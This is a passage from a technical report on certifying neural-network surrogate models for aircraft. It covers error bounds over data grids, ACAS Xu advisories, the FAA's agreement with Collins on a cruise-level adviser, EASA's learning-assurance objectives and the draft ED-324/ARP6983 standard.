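For example, a network might predict braking distance from speed alone, between 100 and 160 knots. The simulated distance rises by at most 20 metres per knot and the network's by at most 25. At grid points 2 knots apart, the two differ by at most 5 metres. Every speed in the range is within 1 knot of a grid point, so the error is at most 5 + (20 + 25) × 1 = 50 metres. If engineers add 50 metres to every prediction, the network cannot underestimate the simulated distance at any speed in the range. This holds whatever the distribution of real landings, whereas Airbus's random samples could only limit the probability of an underestimate. To reduce the limit from 50 metres to 10, engineers would need a step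 of 0.22 knots, or about 270 grid points instead of 30.

A verifier can find L₁. The EASA report includes a suitable property to prove, the sensitivity criterion, which requires that if two inputs are within δ of each other, their outputs are within ε. Proving it around each grid point with δ set to half a step gives a value of ε that can replace L₁h/2. A simpler method is to multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output and add the products, but the result can be much larger than L₁. In the corrected altitude network, the first altitude reaches the output through two neurons with weights of size 1, which gives a limit of 2. The true limit is 1 because the two neurons are never on at the same time. In a network with several layers, these overestimates multiply.

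L₂ is harder to establish if the reference function is a simulation. The steepest change between samples shows only that L₂ is at least that large, and a sudden jump may lie between two samples. As with monotonicity, the applicant needs an argument from the physics or from the simulation's code. For a lookup table, L₂ depends on how the system reads the table. If the system interpolates linearly, L₂ is the largest difference between neighbouring entries divided by their spacing. If it uses the nearest entry, the output jumps halfway between entries and L₂ has no finite value. Engineers can then round the network's inputs in the same way and check every entry, as in the German safety-net design.

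Each additional input adds to the error. Suppose every input, over its full range, can change the output as much as speed does, and engineers want to keep the total error from the gaps at 5 metres.

| Inputs | Values needed per input | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 270 |
| 2 | 540 | 291,600 |
| 3 | 810 | 531 million |
| 6 | 1,620 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

At a million evaluations a second, the last grid would take more than half a million years. Engineers can evaluate far fewer points by using a coarser grid where the output changes slowly, but the grid still becomes too large as inputs are added. Airbus's stress surrogate has 216 inputs, and even two values for each would give about 10⁶⁵ combinations.

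### Where the advisory switches

The bound assumes that a small change in input causes only a small change in output, but an advisory can switch abruptly. Suppose the reference function orders a turn, coded as 1, when the intruder is closer than 6,000 feet and gives "clear of conflict", coded as 0, beyond that. The output changes by 0.5 per foot between 5,999 and 6,001 feet, and by 50 per foot between 5,999.99 and 6,000.01 feet. This rate grows without limit as the points on either side of the switch get closer together, so no finite L₂ exists. A finer grid narrows the region of doubt around the switch but never removes it.

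Engineers can instead apply the bound to the scores. If every score from the network is within B of the table's, both give the same advisory wherever the table's best score leads by more than 2B. The quartiles in the EASA report imply that the ACAS Xu distances are about 2,000 feet apart over most of the range. Suppose that the scores of both the network and the table change by at most 0.002 per foot, that they differ by at most 0.5 at the grid points, and that only distance varies. Then

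B = 0.5 + (0.002 + 0.002) × 1,000 = 4.5

and the lead must be more than 9. At the switch the lead is zero, and it can grow by no more than 0.004 per foot. The bound therefore leaves the advisory unsettled for at least 2,250 feet on either side.

The scores can jump too, as they did where the revised ACAS Xu table penalised "clear of conflict". Moving that penalty into ordinary code, as Julian and colleagues did, would also make the bound usable again. Damour and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting any advisory from the network that was found at the corners of the surrounding box. An applicant who does the same has to show that either advisory is safe near the boundary between them.

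### Inputs outside the domain

Beyond the edge of the grid, the nearest grid point can be more than half a step away. In the braking example, a landing at 165 knots is 5 knots past the last grid point, so the limit on the error rises to 5 + 45 × 5 = 230 metres, assuming L₁ and L₂ still hold there. The network will still output a distance, with no sign that anything is wrong.

A few lines of ordinary code can detect an outlier before it reaches the network, as in the German safety-net design. Camera images are harder to check, because no simple list of ranges describes a valid image. Gariel and colleagues therefore include in their framework monitoring of the model's uncertainty during operation.

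A range check can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose the training data contain only an aircraft's normal landings, at 110 to 130 knots when it weighs 60 tonnes and at 130 to 150 knots when it weighs 80 tonnes. A landing at 60 tonnes and 150 knots passes both range checks, even though the training data contain nothing like it. Engineers can add a rule that links speed to weight, or measure an input's distance from the nearest training input. With a surrogate model, they can also run the simulation for the missing combinations, if the simulation is valid there. Once the training grid covers every combination within the ranges, any input that passes the range checks is within half a grid step of a training point in each variable.

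The system also needs a safe response when a check fails. One option is to replace the value with the nearest permitted one. If an intruder is 70,000 feet away and the limit is 60,760, this makes it seem closer than it is, which usually errs on the side of caution. But if the speed limit for the input is 1,200 feet per second, an intruder flying at 1,300 would seem slower than it is, and the advisory to turn could come too late.

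## Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser and the FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has agreed with one manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, on how the company could get a neural surrogate model approved. The model, called the Recommended Cruise Level function, recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it as a compact neural network that replaces a computationally intensive algorithm.

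An airliner's best cruising altitude changes during a flight. The aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel and usually flies more efficiently higher up, but a strong headwind there can cancel the saving. Finding the best altitude may require calculating the fuel burn at many altitudes over the rest of the route. The network estimates the best altitude in one step, and the pilot can follow or ignore its recommendation.

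Collins deliberately chose a function whose failure would have only minor effects, which places it at level D. A recommendation that is too low wastes fuel. One that is too high could leave the aircraft with little margin above its stalling speed, but the crew can check it against the maximum altitude that flight management computers commonly display.

Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, quotes Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, as saying that the network's function was not a new capability and that the goal was to test the certification path itself. Collins worked on the project directly with the FAA for more than a year.

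### The issue paper

The FAA opens an issue paper when a project raises a question that existing FAA rules and guidance do not settle. The document states the problem, records the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and ends with the resolution. The FAA explains the process in AC 20-166A, a 2014 advisory circular. Because the resolution applies to a particular project, the FAA can deal with a new technology without first writing rules for the whole industry.

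According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins began by submitting a white paper with three kinds of information:

1. The design of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain.
2. The training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and how it trained the network, including the tools and settings.
3. Test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and did what the advisory function needed.

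Cofer, one of Bezzecchi's co-authors, had suggested something close to this in 2023. He thought that, besides the usual tests, a level D network might need an operational design domain, a training data set, a verification data set and a basic description of the architecture. None of this requires analysing what the weights do. His example of an architecture description is a single phrase giving the number of layers, the activation function and the training software.

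The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, a statement of how particular evidence will satisfy particular regulations. They recorded it in an approved issue paper with the special project number SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. Recommending a cruise level is probably an extra function that those standards do not cover. The special project number is consistent with this, because an advisory subcommittee has recommended that the FAA approve such functions through special projects.

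The network's assurance level has to come from the safety assessment, however small a part of the software the network is. Collins could not argue, for example, that a network making up 1% of a level D program needed less than level D assurance. This would matter much more in a level B system, where a developer might be tempted to treat a small network as a minor component.

### Whether it is in service

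After agreeing on what evidence is needed, Collins must produce it and obtain authorisation for the equipment. An aircraft manufacturer or modifier then needs approval to install it. An aircraft that already has a standard airworthiness certificate must go through certification again before it can incorporate AI, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024).

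Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that the FAA has authorised equipment containing the network or that any aircraft flies with it. Ford told the panel that Collins had "proved it could be done", and Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms. The agreement alone does not fully support either statement, because it shows only that the FAA will accept a certain kind of evidence for a level D network. No other surrogate model described so far has achieved as much.

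### The FAA's roadmap

The project fits the strategy in the FAA's roadmap. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. Collins's network is a learned model, and Ford says it always gives the same output for the same input. Developers can assess a learned model once, before it enters service. They may later train a better version on flight data, but that version has to go through safety assurance again. The FAA gives learning systems a lower priority and expects their assurance to remain a research problem for more than three years.

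For learned models, the FAA wants to start with low-criticality functions and work up to more critical ones. It also names three uses of AI to study first. One is a network that efficiently solves equations that are "unsolvable or too tedious to solve in real-time", a description that closely matches a surrogate model. The other two involve recognising features in images and perceiving an aircraft's surroundings.

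The FAA accepts more risk for small drones than for scheduled passenger flights, so a low assurance level does not always mean that a failure would be harmless. The agency writes that level D may be appropriate for systems on small uncrewed aircraft whose failure could lead to loss of control. The kind of evidence Collins gathered for an advisory function might therefore help to approve a network that steers a drone.

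The FAA expects its regulations to be adequate for learned models, because they require only that a system performs its intended function and that its failures are acceptably mitigated. It considers the existing guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate, citing traceability as an example. It intends issue papers to fill this gap project by project. Once several issue papers have covered similar uses, the FAA plans to turn the common parts into certification position papers, scheduled for early 2026, and later into advisory circulars, for which it gave no date. In July 2024 it estimated that internationally harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

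This approach bases the rules on real projects, but it is slow to help other applicants. Another manufacturer cannot learn from an issue paper on one cruise-level function how much test data a fuel-measurement network would need. The FAA could also reach different agreements with different companies before it has a general policy.

### Six characteristics to measure

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that applicants will have to write requirements based on these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. They mention no numerical thresholds, so an applicant would have to propose and justify its own.

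A surrogate model suits this well because its developers can calculate the right answer for any input. The table below uses invented figures to apply the six characteristics to an imaginary cruise-level network that outputs an altitude in feet.

| Characteristic | FAA's meaning | What developers can measure for a surrogate model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Largest difference from the reference function at the data points | 180 feet |
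| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Whether required properties hold inside the domain, and what happens to inputs outside it | Never recommends more than the aircraft's maximum altitude |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | Average difference from the reference function on new, realistic inputs | 60 feet |
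| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Confidence limits on how often large errors occur | 95% confidence that fewer than 1 input in 3,000 is wrong by over 500 feet |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes | Steepest slope of the network, calculated by a verifier | 450 feet per tonne of aircraft weight |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the modelling data | Largest gap between neighbouring data points | 0.5 tonnes |

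Precision and expected error can differ widely, because a network may have memorised its training data. To measure expected error, the developers could draw 10,000 new inputs from recorded flights and run both the network and the original algorithm on them. If no error exceeded 500 feet, the formula used earlier for braking distance would give, with 95% confidence, an upper limit of 3/10,000, or about 1 in 3,300, on the probability of an error that large. This would support the table's confidence entry, as long as future flights resemble the recorded ones.

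The FAA's wording on confidence could also refer to an estimate of how reliable each output is. That would be more useful to a pilot than a single figure for the whole network, but harder to verify.

Developers can combine precision, sensitivity and completeness in the grid-density bound from the discussion of data coverage, which limits the error at every input. Suppose for simplicity that only the aircraft's weight varies and that the reference function changes by at most 300 feet per tonne. No weight is more than 0.25 tonnes from a data point, so the error is at most

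180 + (450 + 300) × 0.25 = 367.5 feet

But the figure of 300 feet per tonne is the sensitivity of the reference function, and the six characteristics do not include that sensitivity. An applicant could measure everything on the FAA's list and still not know how large the error might be between data points.

Sensitivity is also hard to interpret without the reference function. The best altitude depends on weight, so a network that hardly responded to weight would be wrong. The developers should compare the network's slope with the reference function's instead of minimizing the network's slope. They should also measure the slope before the system rounds its output to an altitude that air traffic control can assign. If the permitted altitudes are 34,000 and 36,000 feet, a change in the network's output from 34,999 to 35,001 feet would change the recommendation by 2,000 feet. Ordinary code can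 prevent repeated switching by keeping the old recommendation until the new one is clearly better.

### Deciding which inputs count

The FAA defines unintended behaviour more narrowly than Cofer does, as what the model does when an input lies outside the operational design domain. Cofer also includes wrong outputs between training points and excessive reactions to small disturbances. Under the FAA's definition, these would be failures of intended behaviour, and the applicant would have to detect them through the other characteristics.

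Developers commonly define the input domain by taking the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and treating every combination within those ranges as valid. Liu points out in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that this ignores correlations between inputs. A verifier may then report a counterexample that could never occur in flight, which is of no use for certification.

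Suppose the cruise-level network's training data contain aircraft weighing 60 to 70 tonnes with 500 nautical miles to go, and 70 to 80 tonnes with 3,000 miles to go. The separate ranges would allow an 80-tonne aircraft with 500 miles to go, although it should have burned much of its fuel by then. Liu proposes using the convex hull instead, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all the data. Here it consists of the distances d from 500 to 3,000 miles and the weights w that satisfy

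60 + (d − 500)/250 ≤ w ≤ 70 + (d − 500)/250

This region has half the area of the original rectangle and excludes the 80-tonne aircraft at 500 miles. The leading verifiers can work with such inequalities directly. Liu, who works at Collins, tested the approach on industrial aerospace networks.

But a hull drawn around the training data cannot show that the data are complete. Some flights carry extra fuel because it is expensive at the destination, so an 80-tonne aircraft with 500 miles to go might be a normal case. If the developers overlooked such flights, the hull would exclude that case and the verifier would not check it for errors. A safer method is to derive the boundary from physics and airline operations, then check whether the data fill it. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center propose something similar in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical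 AI-based Systems* (2026). They group the parameters, separate fixed relationships between them from statistical ones, set physical limits, and divide the domain according to how critical each part is.

Even a complete data set can be badly balanced. Pham (2025), the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, warns in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* that oversampling part of the domain can shift the model. Pham also wants developers to protect the integrity of their data so that auditors can examine them later. For a surrogate model, developers should therefore record the exact version of the reference function that produced the data. The confusion between early and later ACAS Xu tables shows how easily that information can be lost.

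Pham also argues that a component's requirements come from the system it belongs to, so how engineers verify those requirements should not depend on how they developed the component. The six characteristics follow this principle, since nearly all describe the finished model. The FAA has reservations about the planned joint industry standard partly because the standard focuses on the development process instead.

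### Do existing standards suffice at level D?

The Collins agreement gives practical support to Dmitriev and colleagues, who had argued that a level D network could satisfy every applicable objective in the existing standards. Their tables show how little DO-178C asks for at this level. Only nine of its 43 verification objectives apply:

- Three concern the high-level requirements, which must be accurate, comply with the system requirements and be traceable to them.
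- Three concern tests of the finished program with normal inputs, with abnormal inputs and on the aircraft's computer.
- One requires the tests to cover every high-level requirement.
- Two concern the separation of software at different levels and the use of data files, which Dmitriev and colleagues exclude because neither applies to their design.

A developer can meet the first seven without looking inside the network. For the cruise-level function, a high-level requirement might be that the network's recommendation stays within 500 feet of the original algorithm's for every weight from 50 to 80 tonnes. Testers could compare the two recommendations at many weights, enter 95 tonnes to see whether the system rejects it, and repeat the tests on the aircraft's computer.

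The objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance apply to any technology. Dmitriev and colleagues think developers can meet them for a network at every level, although tracking large data sets may take special care. They also say the applicant's plans must cover machine-learning questions that DO-178C does not address, including traceability and structural coverage. The authority would therefore learn about these questions early, and an issue paper is a natural place to resolve them.

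Their proposal to train the network before the software team receives it also resembles the FAA's strategy, which treats the trained model as a mathematical function and implementing it as an entirely traditional task. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not say whether Collins divided the work this way.

The main disagreement is over whether the existing objectives are enough. The FAA describes software guidance as inadequate for learned models and makes no exception for level D, and the means of compliance it agreed with Collins relies on new forms of evidence about the network and its data. Supporters of the existing standards can reply that level D does not require developers to examine the inside of ordinary programs, so it would be inconsistent to require this for a network. Ford takes a similar view, saying that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever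 technology is behind it.

However, a programmer wrote each line of ordinary level D code for a reason, so a program that works at weights of 63 and 64 tonnes is unlikely to do something bizarre at 63.7. The objectives do not mention this advantage, which a trained network lacks. Asking for information about the network's training data seems a reasonable way to make up for this, and supplying it takes little effort when the developers can generate the data themselves.

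### Why the case says little about higher levels

A network that nobody understands can receive Level D approval because the safety assessment does not depend on understanding it. The assessors can assume that the network might recommend any altitude, and the effect is still minor as long as the crew can recognise and reject a dangerous recommendation. At higher levels, some wrong outputs would do serious harm, so the applicant must show that they will not occur or that another part of the system will stop them. The FAA acknowledges that a learned model's failure modes will be difficult to analyse because engineers may be unable to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance.

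The time available to the pilot matters too. A crew can take several minutes to compare a recommended altitude with the fuel plan. ACAS Xu issues a new advisory every second and may have to turn the aircraft less than a minute before a possible collision, so a person could not check its advice in the same way.

Cofer proposes requiring much more evidence for simple networks at levels A to C. He calls for a full learning assurance process and rigorous data management, in addition to the mathematical proof or extremely dense data already mentioned. Developers would also have to demonstrate correct behaviour between training points, stability when inputs change slightly, and robustness near the edge of the domain. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no such proof for the cruise-level network, and level D does not require one.

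The correctness of the original algorithm would also matter more at higher levels. In a 2024 report on fixed networks trained offline, one of NASA's main considerations is whether a network contributes correctly to the system's functions, judged against a validated statement of the system's purpose. Agreement with the cruise-level algorithm would satisfy this only if someone had separately validated the algorithm.

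The FAA hopes that experience with less critical functions will help it approve more critical ones, and it has sponsored research by Paul, Prince and colleagues on how to argue that an AI-assisted runway-alignment system is safe. Service experience alone would be of limited use to an applicant because, by the formula used for braking distance, 300,000 flight hours without a failure would support the level C figure, but level A would need three billion.

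These figures also assume that someone would notice every failure. A pilot who receives a recommendation for 34,000 feet when 36,000 would be better has no obvious reason to report it. An airline could find such errors by recording the network's inputs and running the original algorithm on them after the flight.

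## EASA's proposed rules and the joint industry standard

The FAA is working towards general rules from agreements on single projects, such as the one with Collins, while EASA started with guidance for machine learning in general. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards first" and the American one "applications first".

As of December 2026, Europe has detailed guidance on AI in aircraft, but EASA's first regulations on it are still proposals. The industry standard that would give applicants an agreed way to comply was still a draft in late October.

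### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA explains its method, learning assurance, in Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). Learning assurance extends ordinary development assurance to training. It uses planned activities to show, with enough confidence for the application, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a training process. The trained model must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new inputs and be robust.

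Engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code, then back up the other side through successive tests. EASA adds a second V for the trained model, which makes a W. The unit that goes through this process is the machine learning constituent, meaning the model together with its input and output processing. For a network that replaces a braking-distance simulation, the steps would be:

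1. Engineers write the constituent's requirements, define its operational design domain and state how good the data must be.
2. They run the simulation to produce the data, then divide the data into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the type of network, the training algorithm and the loss function, and set acceptable levels of error and stability.
4. They train several candidate networks and use the validation set to choose between them.
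5. They verify the chosen network on the test set, which played no part in training or selection.
6. They convert the network into a form that the aircraft's computer can run, and develop the software under the existing standards.
7. They verify the converted network, then integrate it with the rest of the system.
8. They check that the earlier verification was complete and that the data really covered the domain.
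9. They verify the constituent's requirements in the complete system, using conventional methods.

The first V ends at step 5, with a verified network on the developers' own computers. Engineers can go back to an earlier step if a test fails, but EASA warns that this may spoil the test set, because they have used it to improve the network. They may then need a new test set, which is easy to produce for a surrogate model.

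EASA accepts only networks that stay fixed after training. Most of its objectives concern supervised learning, in which each training input comes with the correct output. Surrogate models are trained this way.

### Data quality and completeness

Under objective DA-04, applicants must state requirements for the data's accuracy, resolution and origin, and for protection against corruption. Under DM-07, they must verify the data against those requirements. EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the input space into boxes and counting the data points in each. In the ACAS Xu data that the MLEAP team examined, every box for distances between 1,001 and 2,000 feet would have been empty.

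EASA also wants the test set to share no data points with the other two sets, although it may relax this for less critical applications. It prefers test data from the real world, but explicitly allows test data for surrogate models to come entirely from the reference function.

That exception does not cover the ACAS Xu teams that trained and tested their networks on the same complete table. EASA allows surrogate models to use generated test data, but it still requires separate training and test sets. Even with a good technical argument for using the whole table, an applicant would have to persuade EASA to accept a departure from the text.

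EASA's check on the completeness of testing has a weakness too. EASA asks applicants to evaluate performance for all pairs of operating parameters, which can miss errors that occur only when three or more parameters combine. Suppose engineers divide each of the braking network's six inputs into ten bands. There are 15 pairs of inputs with 100 combinations of bands each, and about 120 well-chosen tests can cover them all. But any three inputs have 1,000 combinations, so those tests would miss at least 880 of them. A network could pass even if it were wrong whenever the aircraft is heavy, fast and landing at a high airport. Since the simulation can supply answers for far more than 120 landings, a surrogate's developers have good reason to test beyond pairwise coverage.

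### Generalisation bounds

Objective LM-04 requires a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than in development, and LM-14 requires applicants to check that limit with the test set. EASA gives an example based on the VC dimension d, which measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With n training examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

generalisation gap < √((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

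One public ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters. Assuming its VC dimension is also 13,305, although for ReLU networks it is usually larger than the parameter count, 100,000 training examples would give a bound of 60 percentage points at 95% confidence. This bound limits the gap between the network's training error and its expected error on new data. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks.

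It therefore accepts that applicants can obtain bounds from testing instead. These do not depend on the network's complexity, because the network is already fixed when the engineers draw the test inputs. One standard version is

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is now the number of fresh random test inputs. With 100,000 of them, the margin falls to 0.4 percentage points. EASA names the need for a large additional test set as the drawback, but this is a small cost when a reference function can label the inputs automatically. Like the braking-distance guarantee, the bound depends on inputs in service having the same distribution as the test inputs.

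### Stability and robustness

EASA uses "stability" for two different properties. One, covered by Objective LM-11, is a property of the training algorithm. Engineers should get a similar network if they change a few training examples or start from different random weights. The repeated training runs in the German safety-net study are evidence about this property.

Under Objective LM-12, the finished network's output should not change unacceptably when its inputs fluctuate, for instance because of sensor noise. Applicants decide how much change is acceptable, but the disturbances they test should be representative of the operational design domain. If a sensor measured distance to within 100 feet, they would test changes of that size. The tests have to cover the whole domain, including its edges and any points where the output changes abruptly. For a collision-avoidance network, a sensible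 requirement would limit changes in the scores rather than in the advisory.

LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. Tests should include rare combinations of inputs, inputs outside the domain, and cases designed to make the network fail. In 2024 EASA considered formal verification promising for this purpose, but thought it seemed limited to small regions around individual inputs. That view was already too pessimistic for small surrogate models, as the proofs on the ACAS Xu networks had shown.

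EASA also expects the system to keep checking the range and distribution of its inputs in service. A change in distribution is harder to detect than a value out of range, because each landing may be within range even when an airline's landings are heavier on average than those in the test set. Another objective requires the system to record enough data to explain its behaviour afterwards.

### Verifying the network again after conversion

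Training software stores information that an aircraft does not need, so engineers remove it and often change the file format. They may also store numbers less precisely to save memory or time. Under objective IMP-04, applicants must identify every such change and show that it does not affect the network's behaviour beyond a stated tolerance. If a change does, they must treat it as part of training and verify the network again.

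A small numerical change can alter the advisory. In the earlier ACAS Xu example, the table scores a weak left turn at 10.0 and "clear of conflict" at 9.9. If the converted network stored scores in steps of 0.25, both would become 10.0, and the advisory would depend on how the program breaks ties.

IMP-06 requires evidence that the conversion has preserved the network's important properties. The next four objectives cover differences between the computers, performance on the test set, stability and robustness. Under IMP-11, engineers then test the network against its requirements on the aircraft's type of computer, first as a constituent and then connected to its sensors and other subsystems. EASA waives the analysis of differences between computers if applicants do all verification of the model's properties on the aircraft's type of computer. Developers could often do this for surrogate models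 as small as the German ACAS networks.

Surrogate models are also small enough to avoid a gap in the hardware guidance. EASA says that graphics processors, which large networks often need, will require new guidance. A network of 13,000 parameters can run on ordinary processors, which existing guidance covers.

If a manufacturer moves an approved network to a different computer, it can generally reuse the evidence about training, but it has to meet the implementation objectives again, including the tests of stability and robustness.

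### What EASA says about surrogate models

EASA devotes a short section of Issue 02 to surrogate models, which it describes as less computationally demanding approximations of more accurate simulations. It gives examples from aircraft performance, propulsion and structural dynamics. Many of the uses it lists, such as design optimisation and risk analysis, take place on the ground. All the ordinary learning-assurance objectives apply to these models, and EASA adds two more.

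Under SU-01, applicants must record how accurate the reference model is. Under SU-02, they must identify and reduce the extra uncertainty that comes from replacing it. EASA calls a surrogate of a physical simulation "another step away from reality", and the errors of the two steps can add up:

|surrogate − reality| ≤ |surrogate − simulation| + |simulation − reality|

If a braking simulation is within 30 metres of the real stopping distance and the surrogate is within 50 metres of the simulation, the surrogate can be wrong by up to 80 metres. A manufacturer that reported only the 50 metres would understate the possible error. These objectives therefore address the correctness of the reference function, which DO-178C leaves to other processes.

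EASA wants a surrogate's accuracy to match the reference model's credibility, or the applicant to compensate for the difference. One way to compensate is to add a safety margin to every predicted braking distance, as the Airbus researchers did. EASA also warns that abrupt steps in the reference model can make it difficult to replace, as happened with the penalty for "clear of conflict" in the revised ACAS Xu table.

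SU-01 is harder to apply to a collision-avoidance table because there is no correct advisory in the physical world to compare the table's advisories with. The closest equivalent would be evidence that the table reduces collisions without causing too many alerts.

EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. On the ground, for example, engineers could use a surrogate to search thousands of wing designs and then run the full simulation on the best one. A surrogate in flight cannot be checked this way because the reference function is not on board.

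### From guidance to regulation

| Date | Text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Special condition SC-AI-01 | In force for individual projects |
| March 2024 | Concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance |
| November 2025 | Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses pending in September |
| June 2026 | Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 |
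| Planned for 2026 | Second proposal, for individual aviation domains | Still to come in September |

EASA can make the concept paper, which is not itself law, binding on a project through a special condition. It uses special conditions when existing rules do not cover a new feature. EASA's 2022 special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, requires applicants to comply with each applicable objective in the concept paper. In practice, this differs from an FAA issue paper because the applicant starts with a published list of objectives.

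NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards permanent rules. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2), which include data governance, human oversight and accuracy. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that later aviation rules on AI take account of these requirements. Manufacturers should therefore meet them through aviation certification instead of a separate approval process.

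The proposal contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal was due in 2026 to add these specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. The rules EASA has listed for amendment range from aircrew licensing to aerodromes and include all related certification specifications. In September 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

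NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's three levels of AI. These levels describe how much authority a system has and are separate from the design assurance levels A to E. A Level 1 system assists a person who makes the decisions. A Level 2 system can act automatically while a person oversees it and can override it. A Level 3 system acts with only remote monitoring or with nobody involved. An uncrewed aircraft that followed ACAS Xu advisories automatically could be Level 2 or 3, depending on what its remote pilot could see and override.

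EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper to cover Level 3. The new issue also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic. EASA described it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

EASA does not appear to have approved its first machine-learning system yet, as its September 2026 account of its AI work mentions no approval. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that runway-overrun alerting might come first, followed by traffic detection. Airbus's braking-distance surrogate would belong in an overrun-alerting system, but it is not necessarily part of the product under review.

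### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Applicants also need an agreed way to meet the authorities' objectives, like the one DO-178C provides for software. The joint EUROCAE and SAE International committee that published the 2021 statement of concerns is writing a standard for this purpose, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Both the FAA and EASA take part.

The standard fits between the system standard ARP4754B and the software and hardware standards, which remain unchanged. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines the machine learning constituent as one or more models and the data processing they need, treated as a single entity for assurance. The constituent may contain several software and hardware items or be part of one item.

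This definition could help the safety-net designs for ACAS Xu. The network alone fails a requirement to match the table, but the network, check module and safety net together meet it. An applicant would therefore want all three inside the constituent, but would have to show that the safety net counts as data processing the model needs, which is plausible but not certain.

The constituent has its own development life cycle. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, engineers define the requirements and architecture, manage the data, design and train the model, validate the requirements and verify the results, then hand the model over for implementation under DO-178C or its hardware counterpart. After integration, they must also compare the implemented model with the trained one, because testing the items separately cannot show that the two models still agree.

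Suppose one program converts distances from metres to feet and another runs the network. Each could pass its own tests even if the first mistakenly sent metres to the second. The combined system's outputs would then differ from the trained model's, even though every weight was correct.

The first issue covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and it applies up to level C. The committee plans to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

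Publication of ED-324 has slipped. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation in August, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released that June, still listed the standard as under development. In late October, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page described it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first users may have to interpret the standard without them.

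The delay matters to EASA, which wants the standard in time to support its AI regulations. EASA will recognize the standard only if it continues to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, includes the whole process from requirements to integration, and reflects a wide range of industry practice.

### Why both stop at level C

EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine learning constituents contain no level A or B items. It has little experience of how its guidance works in operation, and no accepted ways yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit the limit as it gains experience. The joint committee set the same limit for airborne systems because its members have not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. In its presentation to the FAA, the committee described the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

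EASA's second reason is weaker for surrogate models that engineers can check against every entry in a finite table, but the limit still applies to them. It depends on the technology and the assurance level, not on the strength of the evidence for a particular network.

A neural network that selects collision-avoidance advisories would probably need level A or B, which would put it outside both EASA's initial policy and the first issue of the standard. The safety assessment determines the level, so it can vary between aircraft. A wrong turn close to another aircraft can kill everyone aboard both, which, considered alone, would suggest level A. Manufacturers have generally developed the software for TCAS, the older system on airliners, to level B. A lower level would be hard to justify for ACAS Xu in shared airspace because, although an uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard, the intruder may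 be an airliner.

Under ARP4754B, engineers can sometimes assign lower levels to independent items that protect against each other's failures, but EASA does not allow this for items within a machine learning constituent. A developer therefore could not justify level C for the network on the grounds that a level B check module and safety net would catch its mistakes. Moving the safety net outside the constituent might make that argument possible, but the requirement to match the table would then apply to something larger than the constituent.

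The binary decision diagrams for ACAS Xu avoid this restriction because they contain no trained model. A manufacturer could submit them at level B under the existing standards if it solved the problem of the missing scores.

The limit would still allow a manufacturer with a level D network to apply later to use it at level C. EASA would expect the manufacturer to identify the additional objectives and fill the gaps in its evidence, but it could reuse the evidence it already had. Level C is also the first level at which the new standard would offer a clear advantage over existing ones, since the argument by Dmitriev and colleagues for using DO-178C alone extends only to level D.

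### Examining the process or the finished model

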